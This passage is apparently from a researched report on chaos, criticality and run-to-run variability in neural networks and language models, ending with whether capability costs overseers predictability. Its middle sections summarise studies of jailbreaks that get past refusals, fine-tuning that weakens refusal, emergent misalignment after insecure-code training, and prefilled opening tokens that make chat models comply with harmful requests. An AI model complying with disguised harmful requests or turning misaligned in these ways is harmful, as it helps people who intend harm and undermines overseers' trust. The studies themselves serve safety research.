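The learning rate affects how much runs differ. Jordan's classifier was most accurate and least variable at a learning rate of 0.5, and doubling that rate raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that doesn't cause this extra variation. Kwok and colleagues found smaller barriers when they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start or used larger batches. The barriers shrank further when the network was also wide and shallow. But no combination removed the barriers when the change was made before the first step.

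Training can be this sensitive even far from the edge of stability. In the double well described earlier, starting weights of 0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite minima however low the learning rate is, because the loss slopes down in opposite directions on either side of the hump between the wells. Both minima have zero loss, so the two runs end with different weights but equal performance. A network's loss has far more valleys, and early in training a small change can plausibly determine which one a run ends in. Training too close to the edge adds to this variation and can make it harmful.

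### Grokking

Some changes happen suddenly within a run. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then quickly learns to answer those correctly. In ten runs in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), training accuracy reached 100% within about 500 steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of steps.

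In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes truly abrupt only as the system becomes very large. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived one for two networks, one learning a cubic function and the other learning addition with remainders. They trained the networks with added noise until their statistics stopped changing, then varied the amount of data, the noise or the number of hidden units. For the cubic function, with everything else fixed, the outcome depends on

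(number of examples)² ÷ number of hidden units.

Below a critical value, no hidden unit specializes in the function. Just above it, only some do, much as droplets form in a cooling vapor. A network with twice as many hidden units needs about 41% more data to reach the transition.

This is a first-order transition, in which the new state is clearly different from the old one as soon as it appears. The growing fluctuations that precede a continuous critical point may therefore be absent. The theory also describes networks that have finished training on different amounts of data, so it doesn't establish that the sudden improvement during an ordinary run is a phase transition in the same sense. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes that a run passes briefly through a critical state as it groks, but this remains a hypothesis.

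### Induction heads and other sudden improvements

An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, it helps the model complete the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway". Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form during a short period of training, when the model also becomes much better at using its context.

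This change in the network is real. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a simple transformer to 19 quantities and found that the loss dropped when three of them grew and together formed an induction head. Training only those three gave very similar results. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also predicted when the heads would form, using a simple equation that contains only the batch size and context length and works regardless of the model's size. The paper uses "phase transition" to mean this sudden appearance, which is looser than the physicists' definition.

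A toy calculation shows how smooth learning can look abrupt. Suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights, a, b and c, and should output the input unchanged, so that the loss is (abc − 1)²/2. If all three weights start at 0.01 and learn in infinitesimally small steps, their product takes about 98 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9, without anything crossing a stability threshold. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, so learning is extremely slow while all of them are small. Doubling the starting weights roughly halves the time the product takes to reach 0.1.

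Other jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each digit of a 40-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time. A steady improvement in accuracy per digit looks like a sudden new ability if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Skeptics have used this argument to explain why some abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger language models.

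Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the way ability is measured can't explain every sudden jump. They trained hundreds of small transformers with different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a developer who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

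The researchers found the same pattern in a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with random weights, and retrained them on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, while others scored near zero. All the copies of a model three times as large learned the format. This suggests that when a model is near the size at which an ability first appears, a developer may be able to predict how often training will produce the ability, but not whether the next run will.

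### Warnings from inside the network

Accuracy and loss on the training data do not predict grokking, because a network that has memorized its examples may generalize soon or never. Measurements of the weights can give advance warning. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse*, a measure of how evenly the network uses its available directions fell steadily and crossed a threshold before test accuracy rose. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a curvature measure that rises 10- to 1,000-fold, beginning 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalizes. The overall size of the weights is less useful because, according to *ILDR* (2026), it typically changes during or after the transition.

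Most of these results come from small networks on artificial tasks where researchers already expected grokking. To rely on such a measure, a developer would need to know how often it changes in runs that never generalize. Internal measures can also depend on the random seed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites an analysis of 146 internal features in which the feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs.

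### Refusal differs from run to run

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination. The models complied with more harmful requests in every case, so the direction of the change was predictable, but its size was less predictable. In the most extreme case, two models that were trained with different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

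Jordan's point about limited test sets applies here. The test had 440 requests. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the best and worst of five equally safe models would typically differ by up to 4 or 5 points. The observed gap of 9 points is about twice that, but it is the largest of many gaps.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, then tested the 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the two models' failure rates on individual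 prompts agreed.

| What the two models share | Correlation of their failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run has almost as much effect as new data on which jailbreaks work. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the data.

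The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so both repeats began with identical weights and received the same data in the same order. The only differences were tiny variations in how the processors carried out the calculations, yet the repeats' failure rates correlated at just 0.851. For that dataset, runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814. The sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found in image classifiers thus seems to extend to language model pretraining, and it affects how the models respond to attacks.

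Overall failure rates also varied, with a single model's rate typically differing by 3.4 points from the average for its dataset. If failures on different prompts were independent, as the errors of Jordan's classifiers nearly were, an average over 3,212 prompts could vary by at most 0.9 points. So some runs produce models that are weaker across many prompts, and testing on more prompts won't remove this variation. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

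Refusal may vary more than accuracy. The figure of 3.4 points is about a hundred times Jordan's 0.033, but the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Jailbreaks are deliberately unusual inputs, and Jordan's experiment with sketches suggests that results would vary more on them than on ordinary test questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives more direct evidence that refusal can differ between models with similar capability. It split one pretraining run into branches that differed only in the last 1% or so of the data. After initial fine-tuning, the branches were closely matched in capability and refusal, but identical further training then reduced refusal by different amounts. The branches differed in data rather than seed, but the result shows that models with matching test scores can respond differently to later training.

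Some safety measures vary less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. The largest difference, 8 points, was in how often the model refused harmless requests. Changing the training data had much larger effects than changing the seed. There seems to be no comparable measurement for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

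### Misalignment after fine-tuning

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. It compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, scoring their answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. Seven models showed no significant effect. The table gives the drop in score for the other five, with asterisks marking statistically significant drops.

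| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

In three models, a developer who used only the first seed would have found no significant misalignment. The seeds may differ less than this suggests, because similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In Llama, however, the drop was twice as large with the second seed.

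Other researchers found less variation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the training data fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may be less consistent. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes, with three random seeds each, and measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The scores for one scheme were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, a wider spread than the difference between the schemes. But large effects can be detected even with few runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) treated each training run as one observation and found significant differences in misalignment with four or five runs per condition.

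There is conflicting evidence on whether misalignment has early warning signs. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Arnold and Lörch that the size of the gradient peaks well before behavior changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no internal signal that consistently predicted the onset of misalignment.

These experiments also don't show whether closeness to the edge of stability contributes to the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o by cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, but a lower rate also changes the weights less overall. Stopping early also worked, since models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared. But the last safe checkpoint depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other,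 so a developer would have to test for misalignment during each run instead of always stopping at the same step.

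## How small changes alter the text a language model generates

A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but generating text also repeats one rule many times. The model takes the text so far as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A sampling rule uses these scores to choose a token and add it to the end of the text, and the cycle then repeats. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later choices, so one changed word can change all the text that follows.

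The simplest sampling rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. It involves no randomness, so the same model and prompt should always produce the same text. This makes it useful for testing how a tiny change at the start affects the text.

### A difference that stays hidden until one token changes

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek ran such a test on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The wording of a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so they changed its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. The change was about 0.0004 in size. A much smaller change would have been lost in rounding errors, and a much larger one would have altered the first token the model generated.

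About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs produced identical tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Eventually the difference was just large enough to change which token had the highest logit. The two runs then had different text as input, and their internal states moved apart quickly until the distance between them leveled off.

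Jaca and colleagues tried to fit an exponential curve to these distances, but the fit was generally poor because the distances rose in jumps. They propose the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before the two runs differ, as a more robust measure of sensitivity. This time varied widely from pair to pair.

They also calculated how each part of the model affects a small change.

| Part of the model | Effect on a small change |
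|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, which processes each token separately | Stretches the most sensitive direction in every layer, and the average direction in all but the first few |
| Self-attention | Stretches the most sensitive direction in every layer, and more so in longer texts |
| Normalization | Removes the part of the change that only makes the state larger or smaller, and shrinks the rest if the state is large |
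| Residual connection | Carries the whole change forward |

Across the model's 28 layers, a small change grew rapidly at first, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank in the last few layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to its initial size. The researchers repeated these measurements on a second model with 3.8 billion parameters, but all their results on diverging texts come from the first model.

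Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token to later ones, so the researchers also limited how many tokens back it could reach. With a reach of one token, the disturbance could not carry forward, and the runs never split. With a very short reach, they split almost immediately. At intermediate settings, the altered prompt went out of reach while the runs were still producing identical tokens, so they stayed identical. With a long reach, the altered prompt continued to influence every choice, and the runs split after a delay.

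### Is "chaos" the right word?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that the model shows key signs of chaos, but their results don't fit the exponential separation that defines chaos. The gap between runs didn't grow steadily while their tokens were identical. At the intermediate attention settings, the runs never split, although exponential growth should eventually have made any trace of the disturbance left in the later tokens large enough to split them.

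A near-tie between two tokens is a better explanation. If the two highest logits are almost equal, a tiny disturbance can decide which token the model picks, much as a tiny difference in the starting weight decided which well a training run ended in. The small disturbance has then grown into a difference of a whole word.

The two explanations differ on how much a smaller disturbance helps. Suppose the disturbance shifts the gap between the top two logits by about ε. It can change a token only where that gap is smaller than ε, and halving ε roughly halves the number of such places. The chance p that a given token changes is therefore proportional to ε, and two runs produce the same n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n.

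| Chance of a flip per token | Agree for 100 tokens | Agree for 1,000 tokens | Agree for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the disturbance is ten times smaller, the runs agree for ten times as long. In a chaotic system with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per token, the same reduction would add only 23 tokens. The first calculation assumes that the disturbance stays the same size and that the runs are equally likely to diverge at every token. In real text, that risk varies because long predictable stretches alternate with places where several words are plausible.

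The term "chaos" fits a modified form of generation. Farid describes a 2026 study by Jones in which the model receives a weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of a single token. This allows the input to change by arbitrarily small amounts, and Jones found period doubling and positive Lyapunov exponents. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation as still to be measured.

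### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Small changes arise even when no one deliberately disturbs the model, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

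Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how often such errors change the text. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 computer setups that differed in processor type, number of processors and number of prompts handled at once. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model worked on 500 mathematics problems, its text differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

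The runs diverged at near-ties, where the top candidates for the next word had similar probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Reasoning models had many near-ties, and they also write long texts, which gives rounding errors more chances to change a word.

This experiment also tests whether errors grow exponentially. FP32 stores 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If errors grew with an exponent of 0.1 per token, the extra precision would delay a split by only about 110 tokens. The model's answers often ran to thousands of tokens, yet nearly all of them stayed identical to the end, so the errors can't have been growing nearly that fast. However, if the chance of a flip were strictly proportional to the rounding error, well under 1% of the problems would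 have split in FP32, and more than that did. Errors may grow somewhat over a long answer, or some parts of the calculation may have been less precise than the format allows.

People who use a model over the internet can get different texts even when the hardware never changes. The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software divides long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The text one person receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers blamed processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes their finding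 that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation whose result depends on that order.

Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, as Chugh recounts in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. The texts first differed at token 103, where 992 runs produced one token and eight produced another.

To remedy this, the lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has adopted the method. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such systems produce bit-for-bit identical texts, although a different processor model or software version can still change the result. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits and do the calculations in 32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of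 the texts diverged, and the method used 34% less memory than storing the weights in 32 bits as well.

Batch-invariant computation removes one source of disturbance, and higher precision makes disturbances smaller, but neither makes the model less sensitive to small changes. Adding a comma to the prompt may still produce a completely different text.

### Temperature as a control parameter

Most applications don't use greedy decoding. They choose each token at random, with a probability proportional to

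e^(logit/T),

where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2. The model picks the favorite 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero.

At low temperatures, small models tend to repeat themselves endlessly, and at high temperatures they write nonsense. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, tested whether a critical point separates these two behaviors. They used the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to generate at least 10,000 texts at each temperature, replaced every word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position was linked to proper nouns later in the text.

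At a temperature of T = 0.4, the correlation settled at a positive value because the texts repeated themselves. At T = 1.6, it faded quickly. At T = 1, it fell as a power law, in proportion to distance to the power −0.2. Correlations in real text also fall as a power law.

They then looked at the share of proper nouns in each text. When distant words are unrelated, the variance of this share is inversely proportional to the text's length, as it was at temperatures above about 1. At lower temperatures, the variance didn't fall with length, so long texts differed from one another as much as short ones did, presumably because each text was stuck in its own loop. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the next token easier to predict but a single text a poorer guide to the model's overall statistics. At T = 1, the power law implies that a tenfold longer text reduces the standard deviation of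 the share by only about 21%, compared with 68% for unrelated words.

The transition was absent in the untrained model and appeared after about 128 of 143,000 training steps. Nakaishi and colleagues found similar results for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for models of five other languages. They argue that natural language is critical, partly because the fully trained model matched real text best at T = 1. This match is weak evidence, because training fits the model to real text at that temperature. The transition's being close to T = 1 is more informative.

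Other researchers disagree about how sharp and how general the transition is. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes shared a single critical temperature between meaningful text and nonsense. But in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), the transition temperatures depended strongly on the prompt. One transition, at a temperature of about 0.5, also appeared in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context. The paper describes this transition as a gradual crossover rather than a true phase transition.

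As in brain recordings, power laws in generated text are not conclusive evidence of criticality. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied an artificial language in which one symbol produces two or three others, each of these produces more, and the last generation of symbols is the text. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so they needed no neural network. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a critical point.

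A simplified version of their explanation shows why the correlation between tokens follows a power law. Suppose each symbol produces two others, forming a tree in which each link preserves 80% of the correlation. Two tokens that are r places apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ r generations back, so the path between them has about 2 log₂ r links. Doubling the distance adds two links and multiplies the correlation by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A correlation that falls by a constant factor with every doubling of distance is a power law. Temperature changes the 80%, and therefore the exponent, but the correlation still follows a power law.

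Kühn and Rosenow acknowledge that this doesn't refute the results for Pythia. The artificial language never produced the persistent correlations that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperature, so tree structure alone can't explain them.

### Repetition loops and the window of coherent text

Farid examined the repetitive side of the transition in more detail, using the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model and the similarly small GPT-2. With greedy decoding, each model fell into a loop on 37 of 40 prompts, repeating a passage typically a little over 20 tokens long.

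A model leaves a loop when it generates a token other than the one that continues it. If there is one serious competitor and its logit is lower by Δ, the chance of leaving at that point is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)), so the model is most likely to leave where the gap is smallest. Farid found that this smallest gap grows with each repetition, because each repeated passage raises the probability the model assigns to another. The first two columns of the table give Farid's medians for GPT-2, and the others are calculated from the formula.

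| Repetition | Smallest logit gap | Chance of leaving at that point, T = 0.5 | The same, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

In most loops the gap eventually stopped growing, so the model would leave the loop if it kept generating for long enough. For the median GPT-2 loop, the model had an even chance of leaving within one more repetition at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 more repetitions at a temperature of 0.40.

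Farid then generated 200-token texts at 12 temperatures and compared them with human writing. A text counted as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages, and as incoherent if a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 90% of them. At T = 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts and 71% of Pythia's passed both tests. At 0.6 and at 0.9, fewer than a quarter passed. Neither test measures whether a text makes sense.

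The best temperature for Pythia was thus somewhat below the critical value of about 1, probably because Nakaishi and colleagues tested how well the model predicts human text, whereas Farid tested how natural the model's own text looks. A small model gives some probability to many unsuitable words, and a slightly lower temperature makes them less likely.

The loops were harder to leave in larger models, but the range of good temperatures was also wider. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the temperature that gives an even chance of leaving a loop within 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Nakaishi and colleagues note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures. They suggest that repetition in these models might appear only in texts longer than most tasks require.

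Farid also gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model whose developers recommend a temperature of 0.6. It reached the right answer within 1,024 tokens in 61% of cases at 0.6, 28% at 0.2 and 22% at 1.0. At 0.2 it never fell into an exact loop, but it kept repeating the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

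Feedback control is possible here, since a program can check the text after every token and adjust the temperature. Farid tried three controllers on GPT-2:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6% at T = 0.3, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and trying again removed all exact loops at T = 0.5, but left 91% of the texts repetitive.
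- Continuously adjusting the temperature according to measured repetition and surprise brought it close to the best value from any starting point. Between 21% and 83% of the texts were coherent, no real improvement on the 82% from simply fixing the temperature at 0.8.

According to Farid, these controllers change how randomly the model chooses, but the text it has already written causes the repetition. Farid suggests acting on the model's internal state instead.

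### Do answers and conduct diverge as much as wording?

Two texts can use different words and still reach the same conclusion. In the experiment on 500 mathematics problems, the wording differed between setups on more than 90% of them, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.04 percentage points.

As with Jordan's image classifiers, average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. The formula for independent errors used there gives a rough estimate of how many change. A problem with error rate e adds e(1 − e) to the variance of the number of correct answers, and two runs disagree on it with probability 2e(1 − e), so the expected number of disagreements is twice the variance. A standard deviation of 1.04 points is 5.2 problems, which gives a variance of 27. Two runs would therefore disagree on about 54 of the 500 problems, or 11%. Answers diverged much less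 often than wording, but far more often than a reader would guess from the accuracy figures.

The model's results seem to be less stable on harder problems. On AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The same calculation implies disagreement on about half of the problems, the most that independent errors allow. That estimate is rough because it comes from 30 problems and 12 setups. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many randomly sampled answers. When they did this with 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation of average accuracy across setups fell to 0.37 points.

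Whether a flipped token changes the answer depends on where it occurs. A critical window is a short stretch of generation that settles some feature of the output, such as the method a solution uses. Researchers find one by cutting a finished text at various points, letting the model complete it many times from each point, and counting how often the feature reappears. For example, if the finished solution uses algebra and half of all solutions do, algebra appears in about 50% of completions from cuts before the window and nearly 100% from cuts after it.

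The rise can be very fast. Suppose algebra and geometry are equally likely at first, and each new token in an algebra solution is twice as likely under algebra as under geometry. After five such tokens, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of algebra, and the chance that the solution continues with algebra is 97%. In 2025, Li, Karan and Chen published a general theory of critical windows that covers language models and image generators. They also found that the windows often coincided with failures on mathematics and reasoning problems.

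A model's behavior can also have critical windows. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's response, and that chat models often complied with harmful requests if someone else supplied those tokens. In such a model, a flipped token at the start could determine whether the model refuses or complies, while one 200 tokens later would more likely change only the wording. A model working on a long task makes many decisions, and each can have its own window.

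The rates at which wording and answers diverge therefore don't determine the rate at which conduct diverges, which researchers have to measure separately. Comparing pairs of runs is a poor way to measure it when the behavior is rare. If a model takes a harmful action in 1% of its runs, two independent runs agree about 98% of the time, nearly always because neither includes the action. Repeating one perfectly reproducible run adds no information, whereas 100 independently sampled runs have a 63% chance of including the action at least once.

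## Whether capability costs overseers predictability

If networks compute best near a critical point, and near-critical networks amplify small differences, better models may be less predictable to the people who oversee them. The argument has five premises:

1. Networks are most capable near a critical point.
2. Training has brought today's models close to such a point.
3. Near-critical systems amplify small differences.
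4. The amplified differences change what a model does, and not only its wording or internal activity.
5. Overseers need to predict what a model will do in each particular case.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true and the first three concern the same critical point. Existing versions of the argument each rely on some of these premises and omit others.

### Versions of the argument

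Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, apply the critical brain hypothesis to language models. They point to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, grokking, and cases where a little fine-tuning or a single prompt turns a helpful model into a harmful one. If a model is near a critical boundary during training, both small corrections and small mistakes should have large effects. They therefore propose that developers look for critical windows in training, concentrate safety training there, and then move the model away from the boundary. Possible signs of a window include a spike or plateau in sharpness.

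This proposal's predictions remain untested. Just before a new ability appears, bursts of strong activity across the layers should follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. Safety training inside a window should need 10 to 100 times less feedback to reach a given standard of behavior.

Earlier results give some reason for doubt. Under gradient descent, the sharpness often reaches its threshold and stays there, so a plateau could cover most of a training run instead of a short window. Power-law avalanches also occur in untrained networks. Supporters answer that the extra measurements require few resources, so developers lose little if the idea is wrong. That is true of taking the measurements, but developers would lose more if they also rescheduled safety training around them. Tiny changes early in training do have large effects, but developers can make use of this only if they know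 which direction the effects will go.

In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI systems could become unstable once they are too complex. They simulated hypothetical systems with scores on 2 to 20 benchmarks, using the average score to represent complexity. Scores generally rise until the average reaches 0.8, after which the simulation changes them by random amounts. A detector recognized the switch within ten steps in 63% of new simulations with two benchmarks and 96% of those with 20.

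Susnjak and colleagues assumed the instability in this simulation. They call the threshold of 0.8 arbitrary, and they measured no real model. They also conclude that current language models will probably level off before they become unstable. Jordan's image classifiers had nearly identical accuracy, which shows that high scores don't by themselves make performance erratic.

A broader version of the argument compares neural networks to traffic, ecosystems and financial markets, without relying on criticality. These are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts respond to one another and to attempts to control them. A city that builds a highway to relieve traffic may attract enough new drivers to make congestion worse. Supporters expect similar surprises from deep networks. They recommend using a variety of models, training models to have limited aims, and not building some systems.

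This argument is about control, and it can apply even when prediction is easy. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people took fewer precautions when cases fell and more when they rose, which kept the average number of people each patient infected, a branching ratio, close to its critical value of 1. This feedback made the ratio easier to predict but harder for governments to lower.

The comparison fits a deployed model only loosely, because its weights are fixed and can't adapt the way drivers do. The system around it does adapt, since users look for ways past its safeguards and developers retrain it. Many of the examples also describe a single attempt at control, whereas a city that measures traffic after each change can correct its mistakes, as any feedback controller does.

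### Whether capable models are near-critical

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained language models on elementary cellular automata. The study addresses a different question from the first premise, though its title seems to support that premise. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colors to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern, some produce chaos, and a few produce complex structures that are neither repetitive nor random.

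Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each selected rule to predict the row one or five steps ahead. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers, to test how useful its existing structure was for solving visual puzzles and predicting chess moves. Models trained on more complex patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Some models trained on chaotic rules did worse on the harder puzzles and on chess, and the researchers infer that an intermediate level of complexity is best. But as a group, models trained on chaotic rules still outperformed those trained on the simplest rules, so the evidence for a peak at intermediate complexity depends heavily on a few rules.

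The edge of chaos in this experiment is a property of the training data. The Lyapunov exponents describe how fast a disturbance spreads in the automata, and nobody measured how fast one spreads in the GPT-2 models. The two rates can differ, as with the weather network whose exponent was about one-eighth of the true system's. A model that simulated a chaotic automaton by feeding its predictions back in would have to reproduce the automaton's sensitivity, but it need not be sensitive when it predicts chess moves. The study is therefore evidence about which data to train on, and it neither supports nor weakens the first premise.

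Better evidence for that premise comes from plain networks with hundreds of layers, which train well only if they start near the edge of chaos, and from reservoirs. Even there, the best distance from criticality depended on the task.

The second premise has good support for some processes and little for others, and the argument tends to switch between them.

| Claim | Where the evidence is strongest | Typical disturbance |
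|---|---|---|
| Networks compute best near a critical point | Very deep plain networks and random recurrent networks | A change in input or activity |
| Large models operate near a critical point | Training at the edge of stability | A change in the weights |
| Small differences change what a language model produces | Text generation | A changed token |

These findings don't combine into one argument. The edge of stability applies only during training, and a trained model's text can be sensitive to a single changed token wherever its layers lie relative to the edge of chaos.

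The third premise also depends on which side of the critical point a network started from. Approaching criticality increases amplification in a subcritical network and reduces it in a supercritical one. For example, if a supercritical network's exponent falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per layer, 100 layers enlarge a small difference 1.2-fold instead of 7.4-fold. In Vock and Meisel's image classifiers, greater capability went with less amplification, but the two small Pythia models became more sensitive during training, so neither pattern is general.

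### From amplified differences to changed behavior

A capable model that amplifies small differences may still behave stably if many different paths lead to the same result. Rounding errors, for example, changed the wording of a reasoning model's solutions far more often than its final answers.

In pinball, skill can make scores more predictable even though the ball's motion is chaotic. Nobody can forecast the ball's path through many bounces, because tiny errors grow with each one. Skilled players avoid this problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at the same high-scoring ramp again and again. Similarly, a programming agent that tests its code and fixes what fails can arrive at a working program by many routes.

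Capability can also reduce predictability without any amplification. A person who always loses to a chess program can't predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. They can still confidently predict that they will lose. The program could be deterministic and far from any critical point. Overseers of a model more capable than themselves may also be unable to predict its specific actions, and measuring its Lyapunov exponent would not help them do so.

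The fourth premise is strongest for differences that arise in training. Repeating a pretraining run changed which jailbreaks worked on the resulting model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that models with identical accuracy but different random seeds can disagree on 70% of individual predictions. But both findings concern differences between models, while an overseer usually has one finished model and wants to know how much its behavior varies from run to run.

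### How consistent are the errors of larger models?

Hägele and colleagues measured this variation directly. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no stable goal at all. For each question they divided a model's average error into two parts:

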